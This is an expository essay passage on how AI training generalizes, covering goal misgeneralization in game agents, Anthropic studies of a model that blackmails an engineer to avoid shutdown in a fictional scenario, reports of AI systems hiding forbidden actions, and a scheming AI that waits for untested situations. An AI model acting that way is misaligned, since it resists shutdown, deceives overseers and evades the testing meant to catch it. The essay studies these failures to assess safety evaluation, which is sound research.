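When a trained system acts in the world, a change in its circumstances can affect more than its accuracy. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn to play simple video games through trial and error, guided by reward. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

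One of their agents, which came up in the dispute over counting arguments, learned to run to the right in the game CoinRun instead of collecting a coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent avoided enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Other games gave similar results. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They trained another to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour and not the shape. In a third game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, it collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although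 the extra keys were worthless.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, perhaps because the substitutes are simpler. CoinRun is thus a small example of the worry in *You Are What You Eat* that a preference for simple rules can select the wrong rule.

The counting argument does no better, though, since the agent learned one of the two rules a person might have guessed. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved its behaviour.

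Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied the same question in language models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started from a failure the company had found in several developers' models. In a fictional scenario, a model acting on its own learns that engineers plan to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmails one of them. At the time, most of the safety training for Claude, Anthropic's model, consisted of conversations in which it had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this training did not cover situations where the model acts on its own, and that Claude fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, such as stories about dangerous AIs.

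Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training the model on scenarios similar to the test. After about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well when given the same kind of opportunity, the rate of misconduct on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for the behaviour, it fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much text, to about 1%. But separate audits of other kinds of situation showed no reduction in misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

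Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice matched the result of the large set of similar scenarios with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on the audits. Documents and stories about an AI that follows Anthropic's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although they were not about blackmail. So safety training can carry over to very different situations, but nobody could have told from a good score on the original test which kind of training would do so.

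In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide a parallel to D'Amour's copies. They first trained each of two language models on documents that discussed a different statement of how the model should behave, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models ended up with different values.

In December 2026 Anthropic still did not consider the problem solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which sets out plans for the group studying the inner workings of Anthropic's models, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the evidence no longer comes only from games and fictional scenarios.

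### Chance or an opponent

The claims differ partly in what picks the case that a model has to handle.

| "For all" claim | What picks the case | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Every function in the class | Ordinary training | Bad functions exist, but training almost never returns them |
| Every data source | A new camera, hospital or collection of images | Losses often follow a regular pattern, but some are severe and hard to foresee |
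| Every situation outside training | Whatever the developers left out | Some training carries over widely and some only narrowly |
| Every input | Ordinary use | Errors occur at about the rate measured on the test set |
| Every input | An attacker | Undefended image networks fail on almost every image, and the best defended ones on about one in four |

The last two rows concern the same claim and the same networks. Average success is good evidence when cases arise by chance, because future cases will then resemble past ones. It is much weaker evidence when someone searches for a bad case, because the search can find inputs that chance would not produce in the system's lifetime.

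Suppose a model fails on one in a million typical inputs. A test on 10,000 typical inputs has a 99% chance of showing no failures. Testers would need about 3 million typical inputs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million. An attacker who finds a single failing input can use it repeatedly, so the failure rate on that attacker's inputs can be 100%.

The searcher can also be the AI itself. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incompetent agent only causes accidents. The competent agent partly chooses the situations it meets, so they no longer resemble a random sample. A scheming AI would be the extreme case, because it would wait for a situation unlike any in its tests.

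Researchers at the Alignment Research Center are looking for a method that falls between average-case and worst-case analysis. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hoped-for method, which would estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the structure of the trained network, even if the failure were too rare to appear in testing. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate. The method would still need a description of the inputs the model will meet, and an attacker can change those inputs.

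### Where the pessimists may be wrong again

Optimists can reply that worst-case arguments have been too pessimistic about these other claims as well. In theory, a change of data source could have almost any effect on accuracy, but Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on the new source often rises in a nearly straight line with accuracy on the original. Recht and colleagues found that the best ImageNet models lost slightly less accuracy on fresh images than weaker models did, whereas the newest models should have lost the most if years of reusing the test images had inflated the scores. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, which is why people can use image classifiers every day without meeting them.

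The fix for CoinRun also worked better than a pessimist would expect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed at random within the last fifth of each level. The agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one. Language models generalize in a similar way when they follow instructions in languages that hardly appear in their instruction training.

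Recent work on alignment further supports the optimists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*) had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods greatly reduced the misbehaviour, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to long simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. These results qualify Lindsey's judgement by showing that some alignment training generalizes well.

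This is a good case against assuming the worst whenever a model is used on something new. It is strongest for changes that arise by chance and that someone can measure. The CoinRun fix required the designers to notice that the coin's position mattered, and in a more complicated task they might not know what to vary. The comparison of tumour models shows that better-than-expected results on ten data sets don't guarantee the same on an eleventh. The case hardly applies to attackers, against whom the optimistic results failed, as the 12 defences for language models did.

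Evan Hubinger, who defended a version of the counting argument against Belrose and Pope, accepts much of the optimists' evidence about current systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he calls most of today's language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved on their tests of fictional dilemmas, but add that their methods cannot yet rule out situations in which it would choose to take catastrophic action.

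Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, and they distinguish these from problems where flawed human judgement would let errors pass unnoticed. For the measurable failures, developers can test whether a pessimistic forecast is wrong, as they did for overfitting. Scheming belongs to the second group as long as developers can test for it only by observing the model's behaviour.
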